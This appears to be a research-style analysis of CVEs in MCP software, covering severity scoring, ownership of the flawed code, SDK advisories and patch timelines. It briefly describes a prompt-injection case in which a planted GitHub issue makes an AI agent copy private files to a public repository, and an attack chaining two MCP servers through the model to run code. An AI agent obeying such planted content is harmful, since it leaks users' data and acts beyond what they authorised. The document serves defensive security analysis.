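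eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026) describes the priorities as flaws that attackers are known to exploit, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software. Other records still get an NVD page, but with the label "Lowest Priority". Anyone can email NIST to ask for a score, and NIST will consider the request as resources allow.

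The reason is the volume of submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 and was nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year earlier. NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

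Abdullahi (2026) reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that the year's CVE count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. At its record 2025 pace, NIST could have enriched fewer than half of them. The arrangement may change again, since NIST asked the public in August for ideas on modernising the database, as Poireault (2026) reported in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*.

NIST also moved its backlog of unenriched records from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". CVE-2025-68145, which dates from December 2025, seems to have avoided the move by one day. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) still listed NVD's status as "Awaiting Analysis" in early April. NVD's *CVE-2025-68145 Detail* was last modified on 14 April and by then included a list of affected software, so an analyst had probably just processed the record. If the analysis had come later, the flaw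 might now have only GitHub's score of 6.4 and no Critical score.

This timing also makes NVD an unlikely source for the dataset's ratings. The snapshot stops in February 2026, when NVD had not yet scored CVE-2025-68145. NVD's *CVE-2025-68144 Detail* (2025) likewise listed only GitHub's score of 6.3 at first. The ratings may instead be based on publicity about the flaws. Intruder's page for CVE-2025-68143 collects social media posts from January 2026, some of which call all three flaws critical.

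Someone tallying severity has to decide what to do with a record that NVD hasn't scored, and each of the options has a cost:

- **Leave the record out.** This removes flaws in small projects first, since few of them are likely to meet NIST's priorities.
- **Treat the missing score as zero.** Strobes, a security vendor, appears to have done this in February 2026, when its page called CVE-2025-68144 "a low severity vulnerability" with a score of 0.0.
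- **Use the CNA's score.** This is the most sensible choice, but it mixes CVSS versions. OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), updated in July 2026, has only GitHub's 6.4.

A tally that used NVD's score where it existed and the CNA's otherwise would have counted CVE-2025-68145 as Medium in February 2026 and Critical in October. Under the policy, a flaw similar to these three published today would probably get a Medium score from GitHub and none from NVD. The share of severe MCP flaws could therefore fall after April 2026 even if developers kept making the same mistakes. A fair comparison of the two periods would use one CVSS version and one type of scorer throughout.

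### Whether CNAs score alike

Because NVD scores few of these flaws, it matters more whether different CNAs would give similar flaws similar scores. The cleanest test is to have two organisations score the same flaw under the same version of CVSS. The closest example is Markdownify's first request forgery flaw, for which Snyk's and GitHub's version 4.0 scores differ by 1.3 points, enough to move it from High to Medium.

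GitHub's scores for the git server flaws are 0.8 to 2.7 points below NVD's, but most of that gap may come from the CVSS version, since GitHub used 4.0 and NVD used 3.1. These flaws therefore add little evidence that GitHub scores low. NVD and GitLab both used 3.1, and their scores are identical for two of the three flaws and differ by a single input for the third. In this small set, scores vary more with the version than with the scorer.

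That leaves one like-for-like comparison, which is too little to show that GitHub is systematically lenient or Snyk strict. The question matters because GitHub assigns so many identifiers. GCVE lists 7,646 records from GitHub in the 180 days before its October 2026 copy, about 42 a day. If GitHub tends to place the harm from MCP servers on subsequent systems, as it did with all three git flaws, that alone would keep many of the ecosystem's flaws out of the top two severity bands.

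### Privileged access or selective reporting

He et al. suggest that MCP flaws may be more severe because the servers often have privileged access to files, databases and other services, so an ordinary mistake does more damage. They also warn that their sample is small and depends on what people disclose.

The git server is some evidence for the first explanation. It runs with its user's permissions, and Cyata says the flaws let an attacker delete files or read them into the model's context. But a vulnerable library in a web application also runs with the application's permissions, and GitHub's advisories include many such libraries. Privileged access would explain the gap only if MCP servers had more of it than the software in the reference group, and the paper doesn't compare the two.

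A better argument is that MCP lets an attacker combine the access of several servers. The git flaws allowed code execution only when combined with the project's filesystem server. According to The Hacker News, the git server could turn a folder into a repository, and the filesystem server could then write settings that make git run a program. Neither server needed permission to run programs. The model was connected to both, so an attack could use one and then the other through it.

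CVSS handles this badly because it scores one flaw at a time. Computer Weekly quotes a critic of NIST's new policy who says that, in general, two medium flaws can combine to produce a critical result that neither score reflects. By that reasoning, GitHub's Medium scores understate what could happen to someone who had both servers connected.

The combined attack doesn't justify the dataset's three Critical ratings, though it may be the best defence of them. If the attack is critical, giving its severity to each of the three flaws counts the same harm three times. Someone who used only the git server was not exposed to that attack.

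Selective reporting would produce a similar distribution even without any special access. Researchers choose what to look for, and a flaw that gives an attacker control of a machine attracts more attention than one that slows a server down. Command injection and remote code execution make up 11 of the 24 records, and both tend to score high in any software. The milder flaws could easily be among those that never got an identifier, like the ones Shi and colleagues found in GitHub issues.

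However, selection also affects the reference group, because people choose which flaws to report in other open-source software. Selection could explain the whole gap only if it were stronger for MCP. That is plausible for a new technology in which security companies compete to publish first, but no one has measured it.

The records known to be missing from the dataset include two severe flaws, one in mcp-remote (scored 9.6) and one in MCP Inspector (9.4). Adding them to the version that uses GitHub's scores gives 20 severe records out of 26, or 77%, still well above the 50% in the reference group.

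MCP flaws that receive a CVE probably get High and Critical ratings more often than open-source flaws in general, but these records don't show whether MCP flaws as a whole are more severe. A useful test would compare flaws of the same class, such as path traversal, in MCP servers and in other packages, with one scorer using one version of CVSS for both. If the MCP flaws still scored higher, privileged access would be a much more plausible explanation than it is now.

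## Official, vendor and community code

Anyone can publish an MCP server, so a flaw "in MCP" may be in the MCP project's own code or in a program that the project has never reviewed. Sorting the records by owner shows who has to fix each flaw. There are three groups of owners:

- The MCP project maintains the official SDKs, the reference servers, MCP Inspector and a registry of servers.
- Vendors are companies that publish a server for their own product, as Microsoft does for its Azure cloud.
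- Everyone else maintains the rest. People often call this community code, although it includes commercial products such as the Cursor editor.

The role of a piece of code (client, server or SDK) doesn't show who owns it. For example, ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-39313* concerns mcp-framework, a library for building servers that does much the same job as an official SDK but comes from outside the MCP project. Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, a client, is also not part of the project, even though Anthropic introduced MCP.

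A package named after a product may also come from someone other than the product's vendor. GitLab lists an advisory for gitlab-mcp-server, whose 86 tools for controlling GitLab required no authentication. The package's full name shows that its publisher is yoda.digital, so it doesn't count as a vendor's server.

### Who owns the 23 records

He et al. name the product for 11 of the 23 records that remain after excluding the Linux audio driver. Five are in the MCP project's code, three in mcp-server-git and two in the TypeScript SDK. Of the other six, two are in the code generator Orval, and there is one each in the desktop application Dive, the chat program LibreChat, the visual builder Flowise and the toolkit Arcade MCP. None of these six affects a vendor's server for its own product.

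The paper gives only a CVE number, a type of flaw and a role for the other 12. None of them is among the 19 CVEs in *modelcontextprotocol — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories*, which covers the project's code to April 2026. That list omits at least one flaw, CVE-2026-0621 in the TypeScript SDK, but probably not many more. The 12 are therefore probably in code from vendors or other developers.

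| Owner | Servers | Clients | SDKs | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP project | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 22% |
| Everyone else, product named | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 26% |
| Vendor or everyone else, product not named | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 52% |

If the paper's role labels are right, only the six unnamed servers could be vendors' servers. Vendors would then account for 0% to 26% of the records, and everyone else for 52% to 78%. One candidate is the server affected by CVE-2025-9611, a DNS rebinding flaw. It may be the server for Playwright, Microsoft's tool for controlling web browsers. The paper's labels fit this attribution, but they would also fit any other local server that uses HTTP. If the attribution is right, vendors account for at least 4% of the records.

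### The role labels

Without the audio driver, the paper's split by role is ten server flaws (43%), eight client flaws (35%) and five SDK flaws (22%).

He et al. wrongly count both of Orval's flaws as client flaws. They say that Orval can produce MCP client code, but in the next sentence they locate one of the flaws in its "MCP server generation logic". Generating client or server code does not make Orval a client. A developer runs it while building a program, before any MCP connection exists, so "developer tool" would be a better label.

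Flowise is a less clear case. The paper calls it a server, and it runs as a web server, but in OX Security's stdio disclosure it started MCP servers, which is the client's job. Relabelling both products gives nine flaws in servers, seven in clients, five in SDKs and two in developer tools.

Two of the five SDK labels are also doubtful. The paper lists CVE-2026-22688 and CVE-2025-69256 as command injections in SDKs but doesn't name either product. Neither CVE is in the list of the project's CVEs, so if the flaws are in SDKs, the SDKs are probably unofficial. An SDK can have a command injection flaw because it starts programs for the stdio transport, but none of the 34 known advisories for the official SDKs describes one, leaving aside the stdio dispute. The two flaws could easily be in applications that use MCP, which would leave only three SDK records, two of them official.

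### The project's own flaws

The dataset contains only five of at least 15 CVEs in the project's code from before March 2026. The missing ten are three in the Python SDK, three in the reference servers, two in MCP Inspector, and two in the Go and TypeScript SDKs.

The project's 22% share is therefore unreliable. Nine other records missing from the dataset belong to outside projects such as Markdownify, mcp-remote and the Figma server. Adding all 19 missing records would raise the project's share to 15 out of 42, or 36%. That estimate is also unreliable, because the project's missing records are easier to find than those of outside projects.

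Finding all of the project's records is still harder than it should be because databases list it under at least three vendor names. The list of 19 uses "modelcontextprotocol". INCIBE's *CVE-2026-52869*, on a Python SDK flaw, and CVELogic's *lfprojects mcp_registry CVE Vulnerabilities*, which lists three CVEs for the registry, both use "lfprojects". Radical Notion's *anthropic MCP TypeScript SDK Vulnerabilities* lists one record under "anthropic", with a score of 8.7. It is almost certainly CVE-2026-0621, which has the same score in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0621* (2026).

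The entries in the list also narrow the estimate of 19 to 27 CVEs in the project's code by April 2026. Six of the 19 are in the reference servers. Another index lists eight for those servers, so at most two of them are missing from the list. Adding CVE-2026-0621 brings the total to between 20 and 22.

The number has since more than doubled, mainly because of the SDKs. The table shows the minimum number of advisories for each one.

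| Official SDK | Known advisories | Counted up to |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 10 | November 2026 |
| TypeScript | 8 | October 2026 |
| Ruby | 5 | August 2026 |
| Go | 4 | May 2026 |
| Rust | 3 | September 2026 |
| Java | 2 | April 2026 |
| Kotlin | 1 | September 2026 |
| PHP | 1 | August 2026 |

No single database lists all 34 advisories. For Python, GitLab lists seven, and ReleaseAlert's *CVE History* adds two. The tenth Python advisory is for a credential flaw from September 2026, which scores 7.5 or 6.5 depending on the type of OAuth provider (OAuth is a standard for giving one service limited access to another). The Ruby and Go figures come from GitLab's *Advisories for Gem/Mcp package* and *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Go-Sdk package*. With the six flaws in the reference servers, two in Inspector and three in the registry, the project has at least 45 advisories.

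### The same mistakes in several languages

Many of these advisories describe the same mistake in different SDKs. Six concern DNS rebinding, in which a malicious web page reaches a server on the user's machine. OSV's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx* (2026) covers the Rust SDK and links to advisories for the same class of flaw in the TypeScript, Python, Go and Java SDKs. The Ruby SDK also had this class of flaw.

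The TypeScript, Python and Go SDKs included DNS rebinding protection but left it off by default. NVD's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) therefore lists the TypeScript flaw under CWE-1188 (insecure defaults). The Ruby SDK had no such protection. NVD's *CVE-2026-35568* (2026) lists the Java flaw under CWE-346 (failing to check where a request comes from). Searching for only one of these CWE numbers would miss some of the six.

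Another eight advisories describe memory use that can grow without limit. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-53937* (2026) describes this flaw in the Kotlin SDK, whose stdio transport reads each message up to a line break and stores incoming data until one arrives. If the other program never sends a line break, the memory runs out. Ruby's SDK had the same flaw and two others of this kind, in its handling of sessions and of large requests. OSV's *CVE-2026-53965* (2026) describes a similar flaw in the PHP SDK that lets a server exhaust a client's memory. The other three advisories are for the Python, Rust and TypeScript SDKs.

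He et al. blame this kind of recurrence on missing security requirements in the MCP specification rather than on isolated developer errors. This explanation is persuasive for DNS rebinding, because six SDKs in six languages lacked a safe default. It is weaker for unlimited memory use, because although a specification can require size limits, programs that read from a network need them whether or not they use MCP. Someone who finds a flaw in one SDK also has good reason to check the others, which would produce a cluster of advisories whatever caused the flaws.

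### The five TypeScript advisories of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, the project published five advisories for the TypeScript SDK. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026), from a German website about AI, explains that installing the new version alone fixes only two of them.

| Identifier | Flaw | Side affected | Severity | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-111770 | One client can receive another's reply | Server | High | Blocks the unsafe setup, so the developer has to change the server's code |
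| CVE-2026-111771 | The server accepts access tokens meant for another service | Server | Medium | Adds a check that is off by default |
| CVE-2026-111768 | A single request can use up the server's memory | Server | High | Adds a limit that is off by default |
| CVE-2026-111769 | The client forwards keys and request contents when a server redirects it to another site | Client | Medium | Fixes the flaw |
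| CVE-2026-111767 | The SDK does not tie experimental tasks to the session that created them | Server | High | Fixes the flaw |

The first flaw comes from how MCP matches replies to requests. The SDK's clients number their requests from 0, so two clients will normally use the same numbers. If a server creates one connection object at startup and shares it between clients, the SDK can't always match a reply to the right client and may send one client's data to another. The official documentation for four add-on packages showed this unsafe setup, so many developers probably copied it.

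The project had fixed much the same leak in February. OSV's *CVE-2026-25536* (2026) describes replies going to the wrong client when clients share a server and transport, and lists version 1.26.0 as the fix. KIberblick says the 1.x series has been safe since that version, but versions 2.0.0 to 2.2.0 had the flaw. The project seems to have lost the fix when it moved to 2.x. The leak therefore has two CVEs, one for each series.

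Vercel, a web hosting company, also published an advisory about the February leak for its mcp-handler package, which depends on the SDK. In the text GitLab reproduces, Vercel says that the flaw is not in mcp-handler itself and refers to CVE-2026-25536. The leak therefore appears once in a count of CVEs but at least twice in a count of advisories by package, with one of them attributed to Vercel.

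A scanner that compares version numbers will treat a server on version 2.3.0 as fixed, even if its developer never switched on the new token check or memory limit, which are both off by default. For CVE-2026-0621, the regular-expression flaw, GitLab links to release 1.25.2, which suggests that the version He and colleagues recommend, 1.25.1, does not contain the fix.

These five advisories don't cover every reported OAuth flaw. By March 2026, a researcher who publishes as felixbillieres had reported that a malicious MCP server could show users a genuine login page from a company such as Google, then have the resulting credentials sent to the attacker. The attack works because the SDK does not check that all the addresses in the login process belong together. The server attacks the client through the SDK, so readers of a table that labels the flaw only "SDK" can't tell who is at risk.

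### Servers that vendors publish

PolicyLayer's *MCP Incidents* lists several flaws in vendors' own servers. PolicyLayer sells controls for coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in such incidents, but its list includes cases that a search for CVEs would miss.

| Server | Identifier | Flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Azure MCP Server (Microsoft) | CVE-2026-26118 | No authentication on a web transport, and a tool that passes user input to Azure's command-line program |
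| Azure MCP Server (Microsoft) | CVE-2026-32211 | No authentication on a critical function |
| Splunk MCP Server | CVE-2026-20205 | Access tokens stored as readable text in an internal index |
| MarkItDown MCP server (Microsoft) | None listed | Fetches any address, including internal ones |
| GitHub MCP server | None listed | A planted issue can make an AI agent copy private files to a public repository |

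CVE-2026-26118 combines two ordinary weaknesses. A tool that controls Azure has to accept commands, which may be acceptable if only the account's owner can call it. Without authentication, anyone who can reach the server can call the tool with the server's access to the cloud account. PolicyLayer credits the discovery to researcher Ariel Simon and says the flaw could let an attacker take over the victim's cloud.

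The three CVEs in the table date from March and April 2026, too late for the 24-record dataset. The GitHub and MarkItDown cases fall within the dataset's period but have no identifier on the list, so a search of CVE records wouldn't find them. The lack of confirmed vendor servers in the dataset is therefore weak evidence that vendors write safer code. A later vulnerability in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, CVE-2026-14540, is further evidence that large companies make the same mistakes.

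Some products do not fit well into any of the three groups. nginx-ui, an open-source program for managing nginx web servers, includes its own MCP server. This resembles a vendor's server, except that the publisher is not a company selling the product. The server required a login at one address but not at a second that accepted the same kind of message (CVE-2026-33032). PolicyLayer says attackers have exploited this flaw and CVE-2026-42271 in LiteLLM. Both products are in the "everyone else" group.

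### Why a share of records is not a flaw rate

The MCP project owns the affected code in 22% of the 23 records, but that doesn't show whether its code is better or worse than other people's. An owner's number of records depends on how many programs it maintains, how many flaws each has, and how many of those flaws someone finds and publishes. Comparing code quality requires the number of flaws per program, which can't be calculated from the records.

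Suppose the project maintained ten programs and other people maintained 10,000, each with exactly one flaw. If half of the project's flaws and 0.18% of the others received a record, there would be five official records and 18 others. That is the same split as in the dataset, even though every program in the example has the same number of flaws.

Real differences in scrutiny could be just as large. Security companies have good reason to examine the reference servers, because a flaw there attracts attention and developers may copy the code. The median server in the registry census has one star on GitHub, so perhaps nobody outside the project has read its code. The census scanned 14,353 servers, while one official server accounts for three of the dataset's ten server flaws. Dividing records by the number of servers would make official code look thousands of times worse, mostly because more people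 have examined it.

Owners also differ in how they publish advisories. The MCP project publishes advisories even for minor flaws, such as one in the registry with a severity of 2.1 out of 10 (OSV's *GHSA-95c3-6vvw-4mrq*, 2026). Outside the project, by contrast, Shi and colleagues found 18 valid vulnerabilities in GitHub issues. The project's reporting process may also add to its count. According to felixbillieres, people must now report an SDK flaw to the repository concerned, so one mistake in three SDKs is likely to produce three reports.

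The shares also depend on the outcome of the stdio dispute, which would determine whether OX Security's findings count against the SDKs or against the products that use them.

### Weighting by downloads

Adjusting for downloads is one way to account for how widely people use a program, but it can reverse a ranking. In July 2026, the MCP project counted close to half a billion downloads a month for its main SDKs. The Framelink server for Figma had more than 600,000 downloads in total when its command injection flaw became public.

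| | Official SDKs | Framelink's Figma server |
|---|---|---|
| Known advisories | 34 | 1 |
| Downloads | About 500 million a month | About 600,000 in total |
| Advisories per million downloads | 0.07 | 1.7 |

The SDKs have 34 times as many advisories as the Figma server, but the Figma server has about 25 times as many per download. The comparison is rough because the SDKs' download figure is monthly and the Figma server's is a total. A monthly figure for the Figma server would probably be lower, which would widen the gap. But automated builds download SDKs repeatedly, which makes the SDKs' rate look too low.

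Comparing two libraries reduces that last problem. ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-25536* lists 12,600 GitHub stars for the TypeScript SDK, and mcp-framework has 909. The SDK had three known CVEs in June 2026, or 0.24 per thousand stars. With one known CVE, mcp-framework has 1.1 per thousand, so the unofficial library again ranks worse after weighting. But stars measure interest more than use, and mcp-framework's rate would have been zero before that one CVE.

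When deciding which flaw to fix first, it makes sense to give more weight to flaws in packages with more downloads. A flaw in the TypeScript SDK can affect every server that uses the vulnerable feature, so it may deserve attention before a similar flaw in mcp-framework, even though the SDK has fewer CVEs per download.

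## Time from report to patch

How long a patch took depends on which two dates someone compares. Published figures for MCP and for other software use at least four pairs:

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report to fix | A researcher tells the maintainer | The maintainer commits a fix | How fast the maintainer works |
| Public report to fix | The first public notice of the flaw appears | The maintainer commits a fix | How long the flaw is publicly known but unfixed |
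| Fix to CVE publication | The maintainer commits a fix | The CVE record appears | How long a fix exists without a CVE record to warn users |
| Release to installation | The fixed version is available to install | A user installs it | How fast users update |

A commit is not yet something people can install. Markdownify's first fix, for example, took more than six months to reach a package.

Public records rarely contain all the dates needed to measure the time from report to patch. In *Exploited Before It Was Fixed*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) searched the records of 3,758 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation and found a disclosure date for 98%, a patch date for 15.7%, and the date of the report to the vendor for none. A CVE record can name the version that contains a fix, but the format has no field for that version's release date. Most records in the 24-record dataset also lack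 exact dates, and He and colleagues did not check whether the fixes worked.

### Why a coordinated advisory shows zero days

In a coordinated disclosure, the fix and the advisory come out together, so the time from public report to fix is zero whether the maintainer worked on the fix privately for a week or six months. The zero shows that both sides kept to their agreement, but it doesn't measure how quickly the maintainer worked.

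Such zeros can change an average considerably. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 365 vulnerabilities that were patched after disclosure, with a median delay of 13.3 days. For another 147, the two recorded time stamps were identical, and for 13 the patch came first. The median over all 525 would be about six days. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a study of the sandboxes that isolate AI-written code, likewise reports a patch delay of about zero days for coordinated disclosures in the underlying engines.

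A project whose users report flaws in public issues rarely has a recorded patch time of zero, so it can look slower than a project that takes private reports, even if it fixes its flaws sooner.

### An official server: mcp-server-git

The three flaws in the MCP project's git server show how far apart the clocks can be. Cyata, the company that found them, published most of these dates:

| Date | Event |
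|---|---|
| 24 June 2025 | Cyata reports two flaws to Anthropic: the server ignores its one-repository restriction (CVE-2025-68145), and git_init can create a repository anywhere (CVE-2025-68143) |
| 25 June | Anthropic marks the report "informative", a label for reports that need no fix |
| 6 July | Cyata reports the argument injection flaw (CVE-2025-68144) and a way to run code |
| 24 July | Anthropic reopens the report |
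| 10 September | Anthropic accepts it |
| 25 September | Version 2025.9.25 removes the git_init tool |
| 17 December | The project commits the other fixes, and all three CVE records appear |
| 18 December | Version 2025.12.18, with those fixes, comes out |
| January 2026 | The press reports the flaws |

The September and 18 December dates come from the version numbers, which the project bases on the calendar. They give the following intervals:

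| Flaw | Private report to fix | First public notice to fix | Fix to CVE publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | 93 days | Fixed 83 days earlier | 83 days |
| CVE-2025-68144 | 164 days | 0 days | 0 days |
| CVE-2025-68145 | 176 days | 0 days | 0 days |

The project took an average of 144 days to patch the vulnerabilities after Cyata reported them, although it was never late when measured from the CVE records. Anthropic spent much of that time deciding whether there was a problem, and accepted the report 78 days after the first submission. It removed git_init about two weeks later, but the other two fixes took another 98 days. Cyata's timeline doesn't include a reason for the difference.

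Even patch times of zero days slightly understate how long users waited for a fix. INCIBE's copy of the record for CVE-2025-68144 includes advice to update to version 2025.12.17 "when it is released", so the warning came before the fix was available. According to OSV, the record for CVE-2025-68145 appeared at 22:12 UTC on 17 December. Cyata and The Hacker News both give the fixed version as 2025.12.18, so users probably waited less than two days.

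For git_init, by contrast, the fix came before the CVE record. Anyone who updated in September was safe, but for 83 days other users had no CVE record explaining why they should update. During that time, an attacker following the public source code could have noticed that the tool had been removed and worked out why.

### The 53-vulnerability study

Shi and colleagues also measured repair times for the 53 flaws in their study, counting from the earliest public report to the fixing commit. The fixed flaws took an average of 37.3 days to repair. Flaws without a fix had been open for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended.

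Maintainers gave the fix high priority in 33 of the 53 cases (62.3%) and low priority in eight (15.1%). They replied but did not fix the flaw in nine cases (17%), and did not reply in three (5.7%).

The average of 37.3 days probably mixes two kinds of disclosure. Many of the 53 flaws have advisories, and a coordinated advisory contributes zero days or close to it. If 20 of the 41 fixed flaws counted as zero days, the other 21 would have averaged 73 days. Shi et al. don't give the individual times or a median, and they don't explain how they counted a fix that came before the first public report, as with git_init. Counting it as a negative number would have lowered the average further.

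### Including the flaws that were still open

The bigger problem with the 37.3-day figure is that it covers only flaws that maintainers had already fixed. It leaves out the slowest cases, so it underestimates how long a newly reported flaw will stay open.

The paper doesn't state how many flaws each average covers, but its tables imply 41 fixed and 12 open. The high-priority and low-priority fixes add up to 41, and so do the counts for each repair strategy in another table. The 12 open flaws are the nine that got a reply but no fix and the three that got no reply.

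If maintainers had fixed all 12 open flaws when data collection ended, the average time to patch the 53 flaws would have been (41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 53, or about 50 days. The true average must be higher, because none of the 12 had a fix yet.

Going beyond this minimum requires an assumption about the future of the open flaws. The simplest is that every open flaw has the same chance of getting a fix on any given day, however old it is. The calculation then takes three steps:

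1. **Daily repair rate.** Maintainers made 41 fixes in 2,637 days of exposure, or 0.0155 per day. An open flaw therefore has a chance of about 1.6% of getting a fix each day.
2. **Mean.** At a constant rate, the average time to a fix is one divided by the rate: (41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 41, or about 64 days.
3. **Median.** Half of the flaws have a fix after 64 × ln 2 days, or about 45.

Including the unpatched flaws raises the mean time to patch from 37 to 64 days, because the days they have been open are added to the total, which is still divided only by the number of fixes. With only 41 fixes, sampling error alone gives the mean a wide 95% confidence interval, from roughly 48 to 90 days.

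The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The rate is constant and the same for every project.** This is almost certainly false. *Exposed by Design*, the scan of servers on the open internet, led to 68 advisories in about ten weeks, mostly to individual developers. Some acknowledged and patched a flaw within 24 hours, others were silent for weeks, and some had abandoned code that was still running in public, as its early observations describe. If responsive maintainers act early and the rest seldom act, the true median is probably below 45 days and the true mean above 64. With enough abandoned projects, there is no meaningful mean, because some flaws will never get a fix.
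- **The open flaws are open only because observation stopped.** If Shi et al. missed some quiet fixes, 64 days is too high.
- **The two averages cover exactly 41 and 12 flaws.** A flaw with a missing date would change the sum.
- **A commit that claims to fix a flaw does fix it.** This was untrue in four of the 41 cases. Counting those four as still open leaves 37 fixes, and the mean rises to at least 71 days.

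A survival curve, which shows the share of flaws still open after each number of days, would avoid assuming a constant rate. The usual method, Kaplan-Meier, starts the curve at 100% and lowers it at each fix by the fraction of open flaws under observation that were fixed. If ten flaws are still open and under observation on day 30 and one is fixed that day, the curve falls by a tenth of its current height. A flaw still open when observation ends counts only until then.

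Drawing the curve would require three dates for each of the 53 flaws: the first public report, any working fix, and the last check for a fix. Private report dates would allow a second curve showing how quickly maintainers fix flaws once they are told. Separate curves for the MCP project, vendors and everyone else could also show whether official code gets fixed sooner, though 53 flaws would be few for a three-way split.

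### How good the fixes are

The four failed fixes are about 10% of the 41 that Shi and colleagues examined. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 23%. Markdownify's first fix failed in this way. Going by public dates, it was one of the fastest repairs in the record, but it left users exposed to much the same attack.

The average fix changed 203.6 lines of code in 5.5 functions and 3.3 files. Shi et al. conclude that repairs take substantial work, which supports their case for an alternative to code patches. But one very large commit can greatly raise an average, and a commit may include tests or unrelated changes. Many of these flaws can be fixed in fewer than 200 lines. The fix for argument injection in mcp-server-git, for instance, mainly adds two checks on the arguments. A median would better show the size of a typical fix.

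Maintainers replaced the risky code with a safer implementation in 19 cases and cleaned or checked the input in 17. They removed the feature in three cases and moved it into an isolated environment in two. Removing a feature, as with git_init, is the surest of these repairs, but anyone who relied on it has to find an alternative.

### A community server: gemini-mcp-tool

gemini-mcp-tool lets an AI assistant call Google's Gemini command-line program. Its developer is a GitHub user called jamubc, not Google. A researcher at the security company Trend Micro found a command injection flaw in the tool, and the company's disclosure programme handled the report. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) gemini-mcp-tool execAsync Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gives the early dates.

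| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Zero Day Initiative sends the report through a third-party platform |
| 10 November | It asks for an update |
| 14 December | It announces that it will publish without a fix |
| 9 January 2026 | It publishes the advisory, with a severity of 9.8 |
| 23 January | The CVE record, CVE-2026-0755, appears |
| By 30 May | Version 1.1.6 fixes the flaw |
| 18 June | GitHub's advisory appears, with the package name and affected versions |

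The advisory records no reply from the maintainer, who may never have seen the report because it went through a third party. Either way, the flaw was public for up to 141 days before the fix, and the advisory's only advice to users was to restrict use of the product. The fix came up to 309 days after the private report.

The flaw also shows how an early cut-off can lower the average patch time. A study that stopped at the end of February 2026 would have recorded the flaw as open for 50 days, a little more than a third of the time it eventually took to fix, or left it out if it counted only fixed flaws.

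Machine-readable warnings came last. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-0755* (2026) dates the CVE record two weeks after the public advisory. The notes in NewReleases' *github jamubc/gemini-mcp-tool v1.1.6* urge everyone on versions 1.1.2 to 1.1.5 to update immediately. OSV's *GHSA-4h5r-5jm8-jxjm* (2026), which has the version range a dependency scanner needs, dates from at least 19 days after that release. A developer who relied on a scanner would probably have learned of the flaw 160 days after it became public.

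The same programme published other MCP flaws without a fix:

- Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) Ollama MCP Server execAsync Command Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) appeared 171 days after the report, with no recorded reply.
- A sandbox escape through MCP configuration data became public after 162 days, again with no recorded reply, according to Zero Day Initiative (2026).
- One vendor supplied a security contact on the day that Zero Day Initiative asked for it. The advisory came out 107 days after the report and records nothing further from the vendor.
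- Another vendor took 103 days to reject a report. Zero Day Initiative sent more information and published after 230 days.

These cases can't show how often maintainers fail to respond, because the programme labels flaws "0Day" if it publishes them without a fix. They do show that silence has several causes. A missing contact address explains some delays, but the vendor that supplied one within a day has no recorded fix either. *Exposed by Design* may eventually provide a better estimate of response rates. It promised full figures, but some of its 90-day embargoes were still running when it was written.

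### CVEs in general

*Pocevolve* (Tran, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 26,803 CVEs whose records link to a patch on GitHub. For 97.1% of them, the developers had committed a fix before the CVE was published. The median gap was 18 days and the mean was 147 days.

The gap between this figure and the 37.3 days for MCP servers doesn't show that MCP maintainers are unusually slow, because Tran et al. measured from fix to CVE publication, while Shi et al. measured from public report to fix. A single flaw can fit both averages. For example, if a user reports a flaw in a public issue on 1 March, the maintainer fixes it on 7 April and the CVE record appears on 25 April, the fix took 37 days and came 18 days before publication.

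Selection also raises the 97.1%. Tran and colleagues could use only CVEs whose patches they could retrieve, about 7% of all records, which excludes flaws that were never fixed. Shi et al. deliberately included such flaws. A fair comparison would need the date of the first public report for each general CVE, or the fix and CVE dates for every MCP flaw.

The MCP cases with known dates fall on both sides of the median. The git_init fix came 83 days before its CVE record, two other git server fixes came on the same day as their records, and the gemini-mcp-tool fix came up to 127 days after its record. If a CVE record is published long after the fix, attackers can study the fix before most users know they need it, while a long wait for a fix after the record is published leaves users knowing about a flaw they can't repair.

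### From release to installation

No published study measures how quickly people install fixed MCP servers. The best substitute is data from Maven, the main package system for Java. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (Hasan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) followed 832 CVEs from the flawed libraries to the projects that depended on them.

About 82% of the CVEs with established dates had a fixed release before the flaw appeared in NVD. Yet 85.3% of the 1,677 observed updates came after the NVD entry. Most of the updates were routine, and only 7% of a sample of the discussions linked to them mentioned the vulnerability.

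Projects that had GitHub's Dependabot set to propose new versions installed the fix a median of 10.4 days after release, compared with 110.6 days for projects without Dependabot. Those settings were active for only 8.5% of the updates. Teams that turn them on may also be more careful in other ways, so Dependabot may not account for the whole difference.

Hasan et al.'s median delays have the same weakness as the 37.3-day average because they cover only the cases in which a project updated. They found 44,450 cases in which a project depended on a vulnerable library but observed an update in fewer than 4% of them, so the typical delay across all the projects could be much longer. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found a similar split for AI sandboxes, where the engines had patches at disclosure but the products built on them lagged by zero to more than 471 days.

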